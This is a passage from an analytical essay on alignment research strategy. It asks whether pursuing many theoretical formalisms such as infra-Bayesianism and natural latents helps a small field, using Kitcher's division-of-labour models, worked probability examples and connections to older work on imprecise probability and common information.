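These numbers are invented, and they ignore that dividing a fixed group of people lowers each formalism's chance of success. But they do show that the value of another bet depends mostly on what it assumes, and alignment theory looks rather like the second case. Garrabrant contributed to two of the six formalisms, and most of the people behind the first five belong to one small community that grew up around MIRI. In one online exchange, a participant told a fellow theorist to treat MIRI's lack of progress as evidence about his own programme. The participant argued that the two targets were so close that the theorist should react as if MIRI had spent half as long on exactly his programme. The theorist disagreed, because for most of its history MIRI had not made a general theory of agency its main objective. If the participant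 was even partly right, one bet's failure makes another's success less likely.

Recruiting outsiders is the obvious remedy. MacDermott proposed sending junior alignment researchers to assist established academics in fields such as complexity science or information theory and look for connections. Singular learning theory shows that alignment research can adopt outside mathematics. However, Gietelink Oldenziel wants recruits who care about alignment in particular, believe that it needs theoretical progress, and accept that large language models matter. Each requirement is reasonable, but applying all three would bring some of the correlation back, because researchers would differ in their mathematics but share most of their assumptions about the problem.

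Supporters of variety also disagree about how much researchers should share a focus on AI risk. Ammann has seen people become absorbed in the puzzles of agency and lose any connection with AI risk, so she wants the practical problem to strongly guide the search. The commenter aysja objected that nobody knows the basic concepts yet, and that stressing particular alignment problems would make researchers think alike. In aysja's view, the field needs riskier conceptual bets and the kind of open-ended curiosity that preceded the theories of Shannon, Darwin and Faraday.

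I think this is a trade-off that neither of them resolves. A narrow set of questions makes results easier to compare, which the second premise requires, but it also makes the bets more alike, which weakens the third.

Another commenter suggested softening it with a comparison to climate science. Many climate scientists chose their field because they want to limit the harm from climate change, and they occasionally check that their work is still relevant to that goal. Day to day, though, they try to understand how the climate behaves.

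Venture capital also differs from alignment theory in that an investor finds out when a company has failed, because it runs out of money. By Gietelink Oldenziel's own account, a good pocket may have solved three parts of a problem and be stuck on the fourth, with nothing to show outsiders, and there are also many "False Prophets" who claim expertise they don't have. Outsiders can't tell the two apart, so "nobody knows which abstractions are right" can also mean that nobody can tell when an approach has failed. *Disagreements about Alignment* makes a similar point about the wider field, where researchers may not agree on which agendas have any potential because they can't rely on the standard scientific method. Logical induction, for example, has no entry in the 2025 survey, and a newcomer can't tell from this whether people consider it finished, abandoned or absorbed into other work.

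The critic of Altair's essay argued that science makes progress because experiments rule ideas out. aysja replied that a large share of scientific progress came from thinking, as with Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity or Schrödinger's prediction that genes would be made of an aperiodic crystal. Most such efforts fail, but the successes are valuable enough to justify them. The critic answered that those ideas lasted because scientists then checked them against experiments and discarded the mistaken ones. I believe the critic has the stronger argument, at least for a portfolio of formalisms.

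 A few large successes can justify many bets, but only if somebody eventually recognises which ones succeeded and moves people towards them.

Theorists do have some easier tests. *Disagreements about Alignment* proposes that researchers state the assumptions behind each framework and invite others to attack them. The essay on connecting fields recommends starting with thought experiments, which take little effort and rule out a surprising number of bad ideas, then looking for a real example of the claimed pattern, and only then building a simulation. Checking proofs also helps, as when Wentworth and Lorell withdrew a flawed proof about natural latents. These tests can catch a false theorem or an empty definition, but they are much less useful for showing that a consistent, elegant formalism describes the wrong thing.

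### Premise 4: variety supplies the parts of a synthesis

Shimi's main evidence for the fourth premise is Hasok Chang's history of nineteenth-century chemistry, in which the eventual theory of ions drew on several competing systems. *A compositional philosophy of science for agent foundations* makes the same point using the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of human progress as the combining of ideas. One of his examples is eating ants, which takes the right stick, the right technique and the right way of processing the ants. Each is little use without the others, so a society could have two of them for generations and gain nothing. Ideas arise in different people and spread through contact, so larger, better-connected groups find useful combinations sooner.

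The formalisms might similarly each supply part of a theory of aligned agents. Neither infra-Bayesianism nor natural latents is such a theory by itself, for example, but infra-Bayesianism could supply an account of decisions under ignorance, and natural latents could supply an account of concepts that humans and machines share.

This is hard to reconcile with the third premise, which treats the formalisms as alternatives. Suppose three formalisms each have an independent 50 per cent chance of succeeding. If they are rival answers to one question, the probability of getting an answer is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. If they are all necessary parts of one answer, it is 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. A field can contain both kinds, but the same formalisms can't both insure against each other's failure and all be necessary. Among the six, only natural latents and condensation clearly address the same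 question, so the field has less insurance than the number of formalisms suggests.

Parts that people develop separately may also fail to fit together. The essay proposes looking for structure that two fields share while leaving intact what is particular to each, as mathematicians have done in linking number theory with geometry. It acknowledges that making connections without checking them produces noise, and that readers must for now take on trust one of its own examples, the claim that control theory unites biological and AI accounts of agency. Henrich's model offers alignment theory doubtful reassurance, because the benefits it describes grow with the number of people exchanging ideas, and very few people work on these formalisms.

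Time is the other difficulty. According to *A note about differential technological development*, technical fields often move forward by building on subtly bad framings, which give the next generation enough machinery to understand the problem and find a new angle on it. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years will hardly be enough. A pluralist could answer that trying several framings at once reduces the number of rounds. That would be true if success in each round were a matter of luck, since more attempts would make an early success more likely. It would help much less if each generation needed the tools that the last one built, since those rounds have to happen in order.

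### What the argument needs in order to go through

Shimi is the most explicit about when pluralism helps. He pictures evidence as objects scattered through a space. Several approaches are worthwhile if the evidence lies in several places, but if it is concentrated in one, researchers do better to search there together. Several ways of making a problem precise are worthwhile if more than one is reasonably productive, even when one is clearly the best. He is wary of pluralism about the problem itself, because researchers who may choose among many problems drift towards the easier ones. This drift is dangerous when one particular problem has to be solved, though harmless when the aim is general knowledge. He would allow work on other problems only where evidence about them bears on the original one.

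Nobody has shown that alignment theory meets these conditions. Shimi calls his answer tentative and says that the next step is to make the conditions definite enough to apply to alignment. He also points out that variety is not always needed, since comparative linguists have reconstructed much of the sound system of Proto-Indo-European, the lost ancestor of most European languages, with essentially one method. Natural latents and condensation do seem to meet his conditions, because they are two precise versions of one question and both have produced theorems. The other formalisms are closer to the kind of variety he distrusts, and having so many is healthy only if answers about, say, logical uncertainty and the geometry of neural networks turn out to bear on a common problem.

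The other conditions concern how researchers behave. They need to choose formalisms that differ in their assumptions as well as their notation, and some of them need to compare those formalisms. They also need an agreed way to recognise a failed formalism and stop working on it. The field could choose to meet all of these conditions, although the last is hard to meet without experiments.

Shimi sets aside whether a field has enough resources for the ideal amount of variety so that he can work out the ideal first. Even if six formalisms are right by his criteria for a field with plenty of people, those criteria don't settle whether six are right for a field with a dozen people.

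## What is the argument that many formalisms prevent progress?

Critics of having many formalisms in alignment theory think that work in separate formalisms doesn't accumulate, however good each piece is. In most of mathematics, one researcher proves a lemma and another uses it in a larger proof without redoing it. People who know the methods find the mistakes, and newcomers learn the results that hold up from textbooks. If nearly every theorist uses a different formalism, each of these steps can fail, and the field could produce sound theorems for years without getting much closer to a theory of aligned agents.

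### Results that don't carry over

A theorem applies only to the kind of object it describes. Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem assumes a single probability distribution over the observations, so even if it holds for every distribution in an infra-Bayesian agent's set, it can still be useless to the agent.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ each consist of two fair bits, a left bit and a right bit. The agent's set includes distributions P and Q. Under P, the left bits always match and the right bits are independent. Under Q, the right bits always match and the left bits are independent. The natural latent is the left bit under P and the right bit under Q. No variable can be a natural latent under both, because it would have to depend only on the left bit and also only on the right bit. It would therefore be constant, and a constant can't explain why any bits match. An infra-Bayesian who wants a theorem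 about shared concepts has to redefine "shared concept" and start the proof from there.

Ideas transfer between formalisms more easily than theorems do. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the 2020 post by Diffractor (Appel) and Vanessa Kosoy that founded infra-Bayesianism, drew on an earlier paper that had reformulated logical induction. In that paper, a hypothesis can describe one property of the world, such as every other bit being 0, and leave the rest open. Infra-Bayesianism therefore grew partly out of logical induction, another of the six formalisms, but Kosoy and Appel still had to build their own versions of expectation, updating, priors and Bayes' theorem.

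### Criticism that stops at the framework

Checking proofs finds mistakes inside a formalism but rarely shows that the formalism is the wrong one. *Disagreements about Alignment* argues that ordinary scientists can often leave a model's assumptions largely unexamined if it predicts accurately. Alignment theorists can't rely on predictive accuracy in this way, so they have to examine the assumptions directly.

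The Bayesian and the worst-case reasoner who disagreed about betting on a coin are a small example, since neither could prove the other wrong by calculating further. The exchange under Wyeth's essay *We are confused about agency* ended similarly. After several rounds on whether bounded agents have an elegant theory, his critic decided that they had different priors, saw no option but "to point at my priors more vigorously", and left the discussion.

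Some criticism does reach the foundations. *Disagreements about Alignment* gives the example of Stuart Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, which gave technical reasons to doubt a research programme's assumption that human values can be learned under reasonable conditions. This kind of criticism requires somebody who understands the framework well but isn't committed to it, and such people are rare. The essay raises the question of how many people fully understand the research agenda of Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers. Presumably even fewer fully understand a formalism with three full-time users.

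### The cost of entry

Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy warned that their infra-Bayesianism sequence requires "a tower of novel concepts" and can't be read in one sitting. Adam Shimi found it so dense that he wrote an "unwrapped" version, published in January 2021. A newsletter writer who summarised the sequence said he finally understood it thanks to a podcast interview with Kosoy. Others have since published a distillation, a non-technical explanation and introductions to the background mathematics, and somebody offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory. The original post now carries a notice that its notation is obsolete and that beginners should read Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead.

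An agenda with about three full-time researchers has to do a lot of teaching to bring in newcomers. A formalism takes as much effort to learn whether three people use it or three hundred, but with three users, a newcomer has far fewer results to build on and far fewer people to check their work. Someone who wants to judge all six formalisms has to make that effort six times.

Newcomers can still learn a hard formalism, though. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first proof-of-concept program for an infra-Bayesian agent that learns by reward. Fourteen people share first authorship, and the fifteenth author was their mentor in SPAR, a programme that supervises part-time research projects. The agent handles only simple problems, in which each choice leaves the situation unchanged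 for the next one. Still, a mentor and a fairly small project were enough to get fourteen people working in one of the harder formalisms, although the program came almost six years after infra-Bayesianism's founding post.

### No record of what people dropped

Gavin complained in the 2023 survey that the field has "nearly no ratchet", meaning that researchers share no knowledge of which ideas their colleagues abandoned or renamed, or why. A survey of live work can't fix this. His survey listed anything he had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on, so an agenda drops out when its last researcher leaves, without a record of why. Someone with the same idea a few years later may then run into the same obstacle.

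Renaming causes a milder version of the problem. Kosoy wrote about "incomplete models" before infra-Bayesianism, and the founding post announced that infra-Bayesianism superseded all of that earlier work. A reader who finds the old posts first has to find out that they belong to the same project. The authors left a notice in this case, but nobody in the field is responsible for leaving one.

Duplicated work is the most serious consequence. Gietelink Oldenziel, who wants funders to make many separate bets, also said in *What's next for the field of agent foundations* that much of the energy and talent of young people coming into alignment is "being wasted on reinventing the wheel". He named no examples. Infra-Bayesianism and natural latents are worth checking because both have close relatives in much older academic literature, though neither is the work of beginners.

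### Infra-Bayesianism and imprecise probability

Models that use a set of probabilities instead of a single one have "a long pedigree", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*. The philosopher Isaac Levi published a standard treatment in 1980, and the statistician Peter Walley published another in 1991. A closed, convex set of distributions is usually called a credal set.

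One motivation for these models is Daniel Ellsberg's paradox, which *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) works through. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and a second contains 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Most people will pay more for a bet that pays $100 on red from the first urn than for the same bet on the second, and likewise for black. If rewards are linear in money, a Bayesian can't have both preferences, because a Bayesian's prices for red and black from the same urn must add up to $100. But someone who thinks the chance of red in the second urn could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and who judges each bet by its worst case, values either bet on the second urn at $40 and either bet on the first at $50, which is consistent with most people's choices.

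The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized this rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). They proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions, weaker than those behind ordinary expected utility, behaves as if they had a credal set and chose the option with the best worst-case expected utility. The simplest infra-Bayesian agent follows this rule. Statisticians also used this construction. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) represents complete ignorance by the set of all distributions.

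Kosoy and Appel credited this literature from the first sentence of their founding post, which says that their approach builds on "imprecise probability". Kosoy partly rediscovered the idea. She said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that she hadn't read much about the subject when she had the idea, and had probably heard of it only vaguely. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she described imprecise probability as a theory that mostly decision theorists and economists had been using. Her 2024 thesis presents the worst-case rule as existing theory and refers readers to "the classical paper" on the "non-unique prior", a phrase from Gilboa and Schmeidler's title.

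Kosoy told AXRP that the main novelty was connecting imprecise probability with the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward. She also wanted a dynamically consistent update rule, under which an agent who makes the best plan in advance still wants to follow it after seeing evidence. Updating each distribution in a credal set separately doesn't guarantee this.

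Diffractor and Vanessa show the failure with a game. An agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "heads" or "tails", without knowing which of two sets of rules applies. Under COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. Under REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails is right, since it helps under COPY and makes no difference under REVERSE HEADS. The table shows what the agent should say when the coin lands heads, assuming it would have said "tails" if the coin had landed tails.

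| Answer when the coin lands heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads", counting only what can still happen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Tails", counting only what can still happen | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Heads", valued before the toss | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails", valued before the toss | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the agent strictly prefers the plan of saying "tails". After seeing heads, an agent that updates each distribution separately considers the two answers equally good, so it has no reason to stick to its plan. Kosoy and Appel fix this by attaching a number to each distribution, which Aryal and colleagues call the offset. The offset is the expected reward from the branch that the observation has ruled out, which is 0.5 under COPY and 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS. Multiplying the reward still available by the one-half chance of heads and adding the offset gives the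 last two rows of the table, and the agent says "tails" as planned.

Even this problem had been studied before. In 2007, Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff published dynamically consistent update rules for Gilboa and Schmeidler's preferences, and their rules also depend on the plan the agent had chosen. The offset is a different mathematical device, and it makes the objects more general than credal sets, as nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* notes, but alignment theory didn't discover the need for some such device.

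The learning theory looks more clearly new. Kosoy considers an agent that repeatedly chooses among options, each of which determines only a set of possible outcome distributions. In one example, the agent sets a city's traffic lights. The expected number of leisure trips is constant, but drivers divide them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema, and may change their habits abruptly when a light gets longer. Standard methods assume either that each option has a fixed average reward or that rewards vary smoothly from one option to the next, and neither holds here. Her algorithm still guarantees that its total shortfall, measured against the best reward achievable under worst-case driver behaviour, grows roughly as the square root of the number of days, so the average daily shortfall shrinks towards zero. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem is about what a rational person would choose and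 includes no such learning guarantee.

### Natural latents and common information

Information theorists have two old measures of how much two variables have in common. Peter Gács and János Körner's, from 1973, is the largest amount of information that one can compute exactly from either variable alone. Aaron Wyner's, which *Information-theoretic approximations of the nonnegative rank* (Braun, Jain and colleagues, 2016) dates to 1975, is the smallest amount of information that a third variable must carry for the first two to be independent given the third.

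These are the two natural-latent conditions for a pair of variables. Redundancy is the Gács–Körner condition, and mediation is Wyner's. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* describes the natural latents problem as a sandwich between them. A perfectly redundant latent carries at most the Gács–Körner amount of information about the pair, and a perfect mediator carries at least Wyner's. The mutual information, which measures how much each variable reveals about the other, always lies between these amounts.

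Suppose two fair bits match 90 per cent of the time. Anything that can be computed exactly from either bit alone must be constant, so the Gács–Körner amount is 0. The mutual information is about 0.53 bits. Wyner's amount is about 0.87 bits, reached with a hidden fair bit that each visible bit copies with an error rate of about 5 per cent. An exact natural latent would have to be as small as the Gács–Körner amount and as large as Wyner's, so none exists. The same gap appears for most distributions, including every pair of imperfectly correlated Gaussian variables. Information theorists therefore already had an explanation for why exact natural latents are rare.

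Wentworth and Lorell's translation result and its versions for approximate latents are new. The classical fact that the first amount never exceeds the last is a numerical result related to their central theorem, but it does not cover two agents with different models.

Wentworth and Lorell mention neither measure where they define the conditions and state the core theorems. They cite Quine on indeterminacy and Judea Pearl on causal diagrams, and call a redundant variable a "redund". An earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Math*, introduces the material as mathematics they "figured out over the past year" while generalising their own results. Others on the same forum have since made the connection. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* restates the central theorem in standard notation, so an information theorist could now check it without learning a new vocabulary.

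The duplicated proofs are short, so repeating them took little work. The separate vocabulary probably did more harm, because it hid useful tools. *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, by Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, generalises the Gács–Körner measure into one that researchers can estimate from samples, and then separates what two variables share from what is unique to each. Anyone looking for natural latents in real data would want a similar tool.

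In both cases, though, the duplicated work was in academic literature and not in a rival alignment formalism, so agreeing on one formalism wouldn't have prevented the duplication. A field that worked only on natural latents could have overlooked Wyner just as easily, and having more people from different backgrounds would make this less likely. The two cases are therefore stronger evidence against the field's reading habits than against the number of its formalisms. The best example of duplication between two alignment formalisms is still the overlap between natural latents and condensation, which Gillen and Chiang have since worked out.

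### Whether forums reward reinvention

When Soares complained that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that their work doesn't combine into larger progress, one commenter blamed mostly the subject itself but partly the culture of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of this work appears. The commenter said people there prefer to reinvent ideas and formalise them in their own way because it is more fun and earns more karma, the forums' measure of approval. Journals, by contrast, won't publish work that fails to build on what exists, even if the new version is slightly more elegant. The commenter thought the community could have understood agency several years sooner if it had built on the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose theory treats the brain as a system that predicts its own inputs.

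Wyeth, who works in agent foundations, expresses a similar frustration in *We are confused about agency*. He criticises an outsider attitude that values cleverness over scholarship and underrates the slow, cumulative progress of universities. One of his critics fairly strongly agreed with this, while otherwise defending the idea that everyone is confused about agency. But the critic had also searched several different fields for insights and "largely come up empty", and argued that if many others had the same result, the field could be fairly confident that the understanding it needs doesn't exist yet.

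The incentive argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Nobody has measured whether posts that reinvent an idea earn more karma than posts that cite it, and the claim about Friston assumes that his theory was the right one to build on, which a field without a paradigm can't agree about. Journals don't reliably prevent neglect of earlier work. Braun and colleagues describe Wyner's measure as "recently resurrected", nearly four decades after he introduced it, because other researchers had found that it sets a lower bound in a problem about matrices. Kosoy and Appel cited the earlier literature in a forum post that no referee had approved. The strongest part of the complaint is that a referee would probably have asked about Gács and Körner before a paper on natural latents came out, while on a forum the question comes up only if some reader happens to know their work.

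### How a paradigm wins

Wentworth advises newcomers that because the field has no shared frames (his word for a researcher's basic way of seeing the problem), they must spend "a lot of effort explaining your frames, tools, agenda, and strategy". He considers such discussion a necessary step towards spreading ideas and eventually creating a paradigm.

Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thinks this misreads Kuhn. He argues that a paradigm forms when someone solves problems that rival schools already consider important, and so proves part of their own approach correct. It doesn't form by ideas spreading between researchers until everyone accepts some weighted average of them. He thinks researchers should talk to one another mainly to learn which problems the others care about, then work on those problems with their own methods. His deliberately varied list of people to ask includes Soares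 and Christiano, as well as Dan Hendrycks, Jan Leike and David Bau, who do more experimental work. He adds that researchers first need to develop their approach far enough to solve something with it.

Kwa is closer to Kuhn, whose winning school attracts converts by what it has solved. Kwa's advice also gives theorists a test that doesn't depend on their own judgement, and the formalisms haven't done very well on it. A reviewer of Wentworth's earlier work on abstraction praised his intuitions but found the technical ideas oversold and underwhelming. A commenter on *What's next for the field of agent foundations* suggested a discussion in which theorists would list the most important problems and then ask which techniques had solved enough of them to justify their complexity. The commenter gave fairly specific example problems, such as defining a goal with limited scope, and guessed that probably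 no current technique would pass. One of the dialogue's participants agreed with the suggestion.

Explaining a formalism doesn't make it win, but Kwa's argument leaves out that other people can't test it on their own problems or translate it until somebody has explained it. Gillen and Chiang could connect natural latents and condensation only because the inventors of both theories, and reviewers such as Demski, had explained them well enough for outsiders to use. A researcher with limited time should probably explain a formalism clearly once, then spend the rest of that time on problems that other people recognise.

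*Disagreements about Alignment* proposes something less ambitious than a shared paradigm. Researchers would try to agree on what each agenda would contribute to aligning an advanced AI system if it succeeded, even if they disagree about which agenda is most promising. Success for natural latents, for instance, might mean a way to check that an AI system's concept of harm corresponds to a human one, which would be useful but wouldn't make the system care about harm. Success for infra-Bayesianism might mean performance guarantees in a world too complex for the system to model, which would be of little use if the system had the wrong goal. People who work in different formalisms could accept both statements, and they would then know which parts of the problem nobody is covering.

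The essay suggests a conference where researchers would try to pinpoint why someone expects an approach to work in the best case and which step the others doubt. It also admits that this might end in impasse and frustration, and that researchers who examine foundations have less time to build on them.

### What can be said for rediscovery and late agreement

Defenders of variety can answer that rediscovery has some value, because an idea that two people reach from different starting points is less likely to be an accident of either one's assumptions. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection, which gave their contemporaries another reason to take it seriously. Wentworth and Lorell began with translation between minds and arrived at conditions that information theorists had reached by asking what two variables share, which suggests that the conditions are natural.

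The rediscovery is weaker evidence that they describe how minds form concepts, since the information theorists weren't studying minds. Rediscovery also confirms an idea only to the extent that the second discovery was independent, and Kosoy had probably heard of imprecise probability before she began. Until someone notices the match, the field has done the same work twice and learned nothing from the agreement.

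The other reply is that early agreement can preserve an error. *Disagreements about Alignment* acknowledges that its own proposal carries this risk, since harsh criticism could rule out a good approach before it has matured. The risk is greater if many people defer to the same critic, because one person's poor judgement then affects them all.

For example, Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism by studying how credal sets failed and changing them. If they had adopted credal sets and updated each distribution in the usual way, they would have kept the inconsistency in the coin game. Their improvement required knowing credal sets, so this kind of progress depends on the reading that the commenter who replied to Soares found missing. It didn't require the rest of the field to agree with them or to stop working on anything else.

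## How far can a small field divide its people?

In 2023, Soares complained that alignment researchers don't stack, which implies that recruiting talented people barely shortens the wait for a solution. If they did stack, four times as many researchers would finish the job in about a quarter of the time. Instead, Soares saw each newcomer with the skill and vision to lead research start in a new direction. Paul Christiano's programme did nothing to speed up that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Wentworth, Shimi and Kosoy each added a programme that sped up none of the others.

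Soares calls the pattern "fine and healthy" and doesn't think anybody is making a mistake. Few people have an intuition that might lead to a solution, and there are so many possible approaches that each new intuition will probably lead in a new direction. Many fields began this way, with individuals going in their own directions and later generations following whoever had found something good. He had also tried several ways to get people who could lead research to take it in the same direction, and had failed.

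He worries about how long separate approaches would take. In his toy model, each lead researcher's approach would succeed after 30 years of study, so the solution arrives 30 years after the first of them starts, no matter how many others pursue their own approaches. If their efforts added together, four people would need seven and a half years.

Soares grants that real paths have different lengths, so extra people help a little. If the lengths are independent and spread evenly between 20 and 40 years, and everybody starts at once, one path takes 30 years on average and the shortest of ten takes about 22. Ten times the people would therefore cut the wait by roughly a quarter, compared with nine tenths if their work added up perfectly.

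One reader found this too bleak, pointing out that interpretability already has several groups working in parallel and that a researcher who has failed for years to win anyone over may simply have an unproductive idea. The reader also thought that too many people try to invent their own strategy from scratch, when they could use their own judgement to list plausible agendas and then defer to others when choosing among them. That would help most where an agenda already has work that a newcomer can pick up, which is less common in theory than in experimental work.

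A lead researcher can get help even if no other leader joins them. Soares guesses that support staff and a few sympathetic colleagues can make such a person about twice as fast. Wentworth estimated at the end of 2024 that working with Lorell had roughly tripled his output. Both figures are impressions, and Wentworth's describes a different kind of help, from one close collaborator. If he is right, each member of a good pair achieves about 50% more than a person working alone.

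The difference between the two guesses matters a great deal when there is a deadline. Suppose ten researchers have ten years and form five pairs, each on its own 30-year path. At double speed each pair needs 15 years and none finishes, but at triple speed all five finish just in time. Wentworth thought he and Lorell needed to become another three or four times as productive to be on track. He had largely given up hoping that the field would soon acquire a paradigm and speed up as a result, and he now expected to do more of the work himself.

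### Why sensible choices can crowd one method

Philosophers of science have worried more about the opposite problem, in which everyone chooses the same method. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Philip Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs and eliminate possibilities, or they can guess and build tinker-toy models. They agree that any one chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use X-rays. But only model-building could have revealed this molecule's structure, so they never find it.

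Kitcher's model describes each method by a return function, which gives the chance that the method succeeds when n people use it. His simplest version is

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here pᵢ is the chance of success with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly a method responds to extra ones. He assumes that at most one method can work, so the community's chance is the sum of the two. With N chemists in all, that sum is largest when the number using the better method is

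n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are ten chemists, X-rays have at best a 50 per cent chance of success, models have at best 30 per cent, and k is 0.3. The formula puts 5.9 chemists on X-rays, so six should use X-rays and four should build models, for a 63 per cent chance of an answer. If all ten use X-rays, the chance is only 48 per cent. Yet each would be choosing sensibly, because a chemist working alone would have a 13 per cent chance with X-rays and 8 per cent with models.

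Ambition can correct this. Suppose the chemists care only about a prize, and everyone who used the successful method is equally likely to win it. If all ten use X-rays, each has a 4.8 per cent chance of the prize, whereas a lone model-builder would have 7.8 per cent. Chemists therefore switch until seven use X-rays and three build models. The community's chance of success is then 62 per cent, almost the best possible, although nobody was trying to improve it.

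The repair can fail if a method needs a critical mass. Kitcher's other return function rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. If a method reaches its full chance with m workers, then for smaller n

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ × (3n² − 2n³/m) / m²

If m is 5 and the other numbers stay the same, putting five people on each method would give the community an 80 per cent chance of success. But if all ten start on X-rays, anyone who switched alone would have only a 3.1 per cent chance of the prize, against 5 per cent for staying, so nobody leaves and the community's chance stays at 50 per cent. Three people who switched together would each have a 6.5 per cent chance of the prize and would raise the community's chance to 69 per cent. Kitcher concludes that laboratory directors who can take their students with them when they switch methods make a science more flexible.

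Kitcher also values stubbornness. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no force could move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. Kitcher is willing to call this choice irrational for du Toit but good for geology.

Alignment theorists don't need prizes to spread out. Kitcher assumed that everyone agrees on each method's odds of success, whereas Soares's lead researchers each trust an intuition that the others lack. Crowding is more plausible at AI companies. Resolution, a non-profit launched in 2026 to pursue theory alongside experiments, thinks most safety research has narrowed to too few approaches. For theorists, the greater concern is spreading too thin. On the critical-mass curve with m at 5, a method with one worker has only about a tenth of its full chance of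 success, so ten people on ten methods might achieve very little on any of them.

### Ten researchers, ten years, ten formalisms

How far a field should divide its people depends mostly on how much work each formalism needs. In a simple example, ten researchers have ten years, or 100 person-years in total, and can choose among ten formalisms. Each formalism has an independent 20 per cent chance of being workable, meaning that it would lead to a usable theory if finished. Nobody can tell in advance which ones are workable, and an unfinished formalism is worth nothing.

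If the group finishes m formalisms, the chance that at least one is workable is 1 − 0.8ᵐ. The table compares spreading the ten people evenly with finishing as many formalisms as possible.

| Person-years each formalism needs | Finished if one person takes each | Chance of a usable theory | Finished if people concentrate | Chance of a usable theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 89% | 10 | 89% |
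| 20 | 0 | 0% | 5 | 67% |
| 50 | 0 | 0% | 2 | 36% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 1 | 20% |

If each formalism takes 10 person-years to finish, an even spread is best, because all ten get finished and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. If each takes 50, an even spread gives every formalism a fifth of the work it needs, and the field finishes none of them in the decade. Two groups of five would finish two formalisms, for a chance of 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent. People who disagree about how many formalisms the field should have may therefore only disagree about how long a formalism takes to finish.

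The right-hand columns also assume that people stack, so that five people work five times as fast as one. Suppose instead that a group of five works only three times as fast. In ten years it does 30 person-years of work, so neither group finishes if each needs 50. Concentrating people then has no advantage over spreading them out. If Soares is right about how hard stacking is, the critics' case for fewer formalisms is weaker than it appears from the table.

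The example changes again if the ten formalisms are one idea in ten notations. They are then all workable or all unworkable, so the chance of a usable theory is 20 per cent whether the field finishes one or ten. If each takes 10 person-years to finish, nine tenths of the work is wasted. If each takes 50, ten people who don't notice the equivalence finish nothing. If they notice it early, they can pool their effort, finish one formalism with 50 person-years to spare, and have the 20 per cent chance. A translation theorem can thus be worth far more than the work of proving it, provided it comes before most of the duplicated work. Partial overlap gives a result in between. If the ten are five ideas, each in two notations, finishing all of them gives a 67 per cent chance.

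### What a test is worth

Now suppose that each formalism needs 50 person-years, but that 5 person-years are enough to tell reliably whether it is workable. Testing all ten takes 50 person-years, which leaves enough to finish one that passes. The probability that at least one of the ten is workable is 89 per cent, so the chance of success rises from 36 to 89 per cent. The test improves the chance of success as much as reducing the work needed for every formalism from 50 person-years to 10.

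This plan is demanding for the researchers. They spend five years apart, each on a different formalism, and then nine of them abandon their own and join the tenth researcher for the remaining five years. All ten must then stack, which Soares couldn't get people to do. Kevin Zollman's models of scientists choosing between uncertain options also address whether a community can keep its options open and then converge.

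The test must also be accurate. Suppose it gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, for workable and unworkable formalisms alike. A given formalism then has a 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 probability of being workable and passing, and the same probability, 0.8 × 0.2, of being unworkable and passing. Half of the formalisms that pass are therefore unworkable, because there are four times as many of them to start with. The chance that at least one of the ten formalisms passes is 1 − 0.68¹⁰, or 98 per cent. The field then picks one of those that passed at random and finishes it, so its chance of success is 0.98 × 0.5, or 49 per cent. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

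| Test | Chance of a usable theory |
|---|---|
| Always right | 89% |
| Right 90% of the time | 66% |
| Rejects every dud but also half of the workable formalisms | 65% |
| Right 80% of the time | 49% |
| Right 70% of the time | 37% |
| No test, two formalisms picked blind | 36% |
| Passes every workable formalism but also half of the duds | 33% |
| A coin toss | 20% |

A test that is right less than about 70 per cent of the time is worse than no test, because it takes effort that could have gone into finishing another formalism. A test that is too strict still leaves the field with a 65 per cent chance of success, because the few formalisms that pass are all good. A test that is too lenient leaves a 33 per cent chance, which is lower than choosing at random would give.

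Alignment theorists' tests are mostly lenient, since they catch false theorems much more readily than wrong formalisms. Experiments could be stricter, but a hurried one may show nothing. In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor that worked by changing natural latents inside an image-generating network. They deliberately tried the easiest method at each step. The editor didn't work very well, and Wentworth later called the project a major mistake, mainly because they had learned so little from it. Such a failure could come from the theory or from the shortcuts.

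### Whether AI labour changes the scarcity

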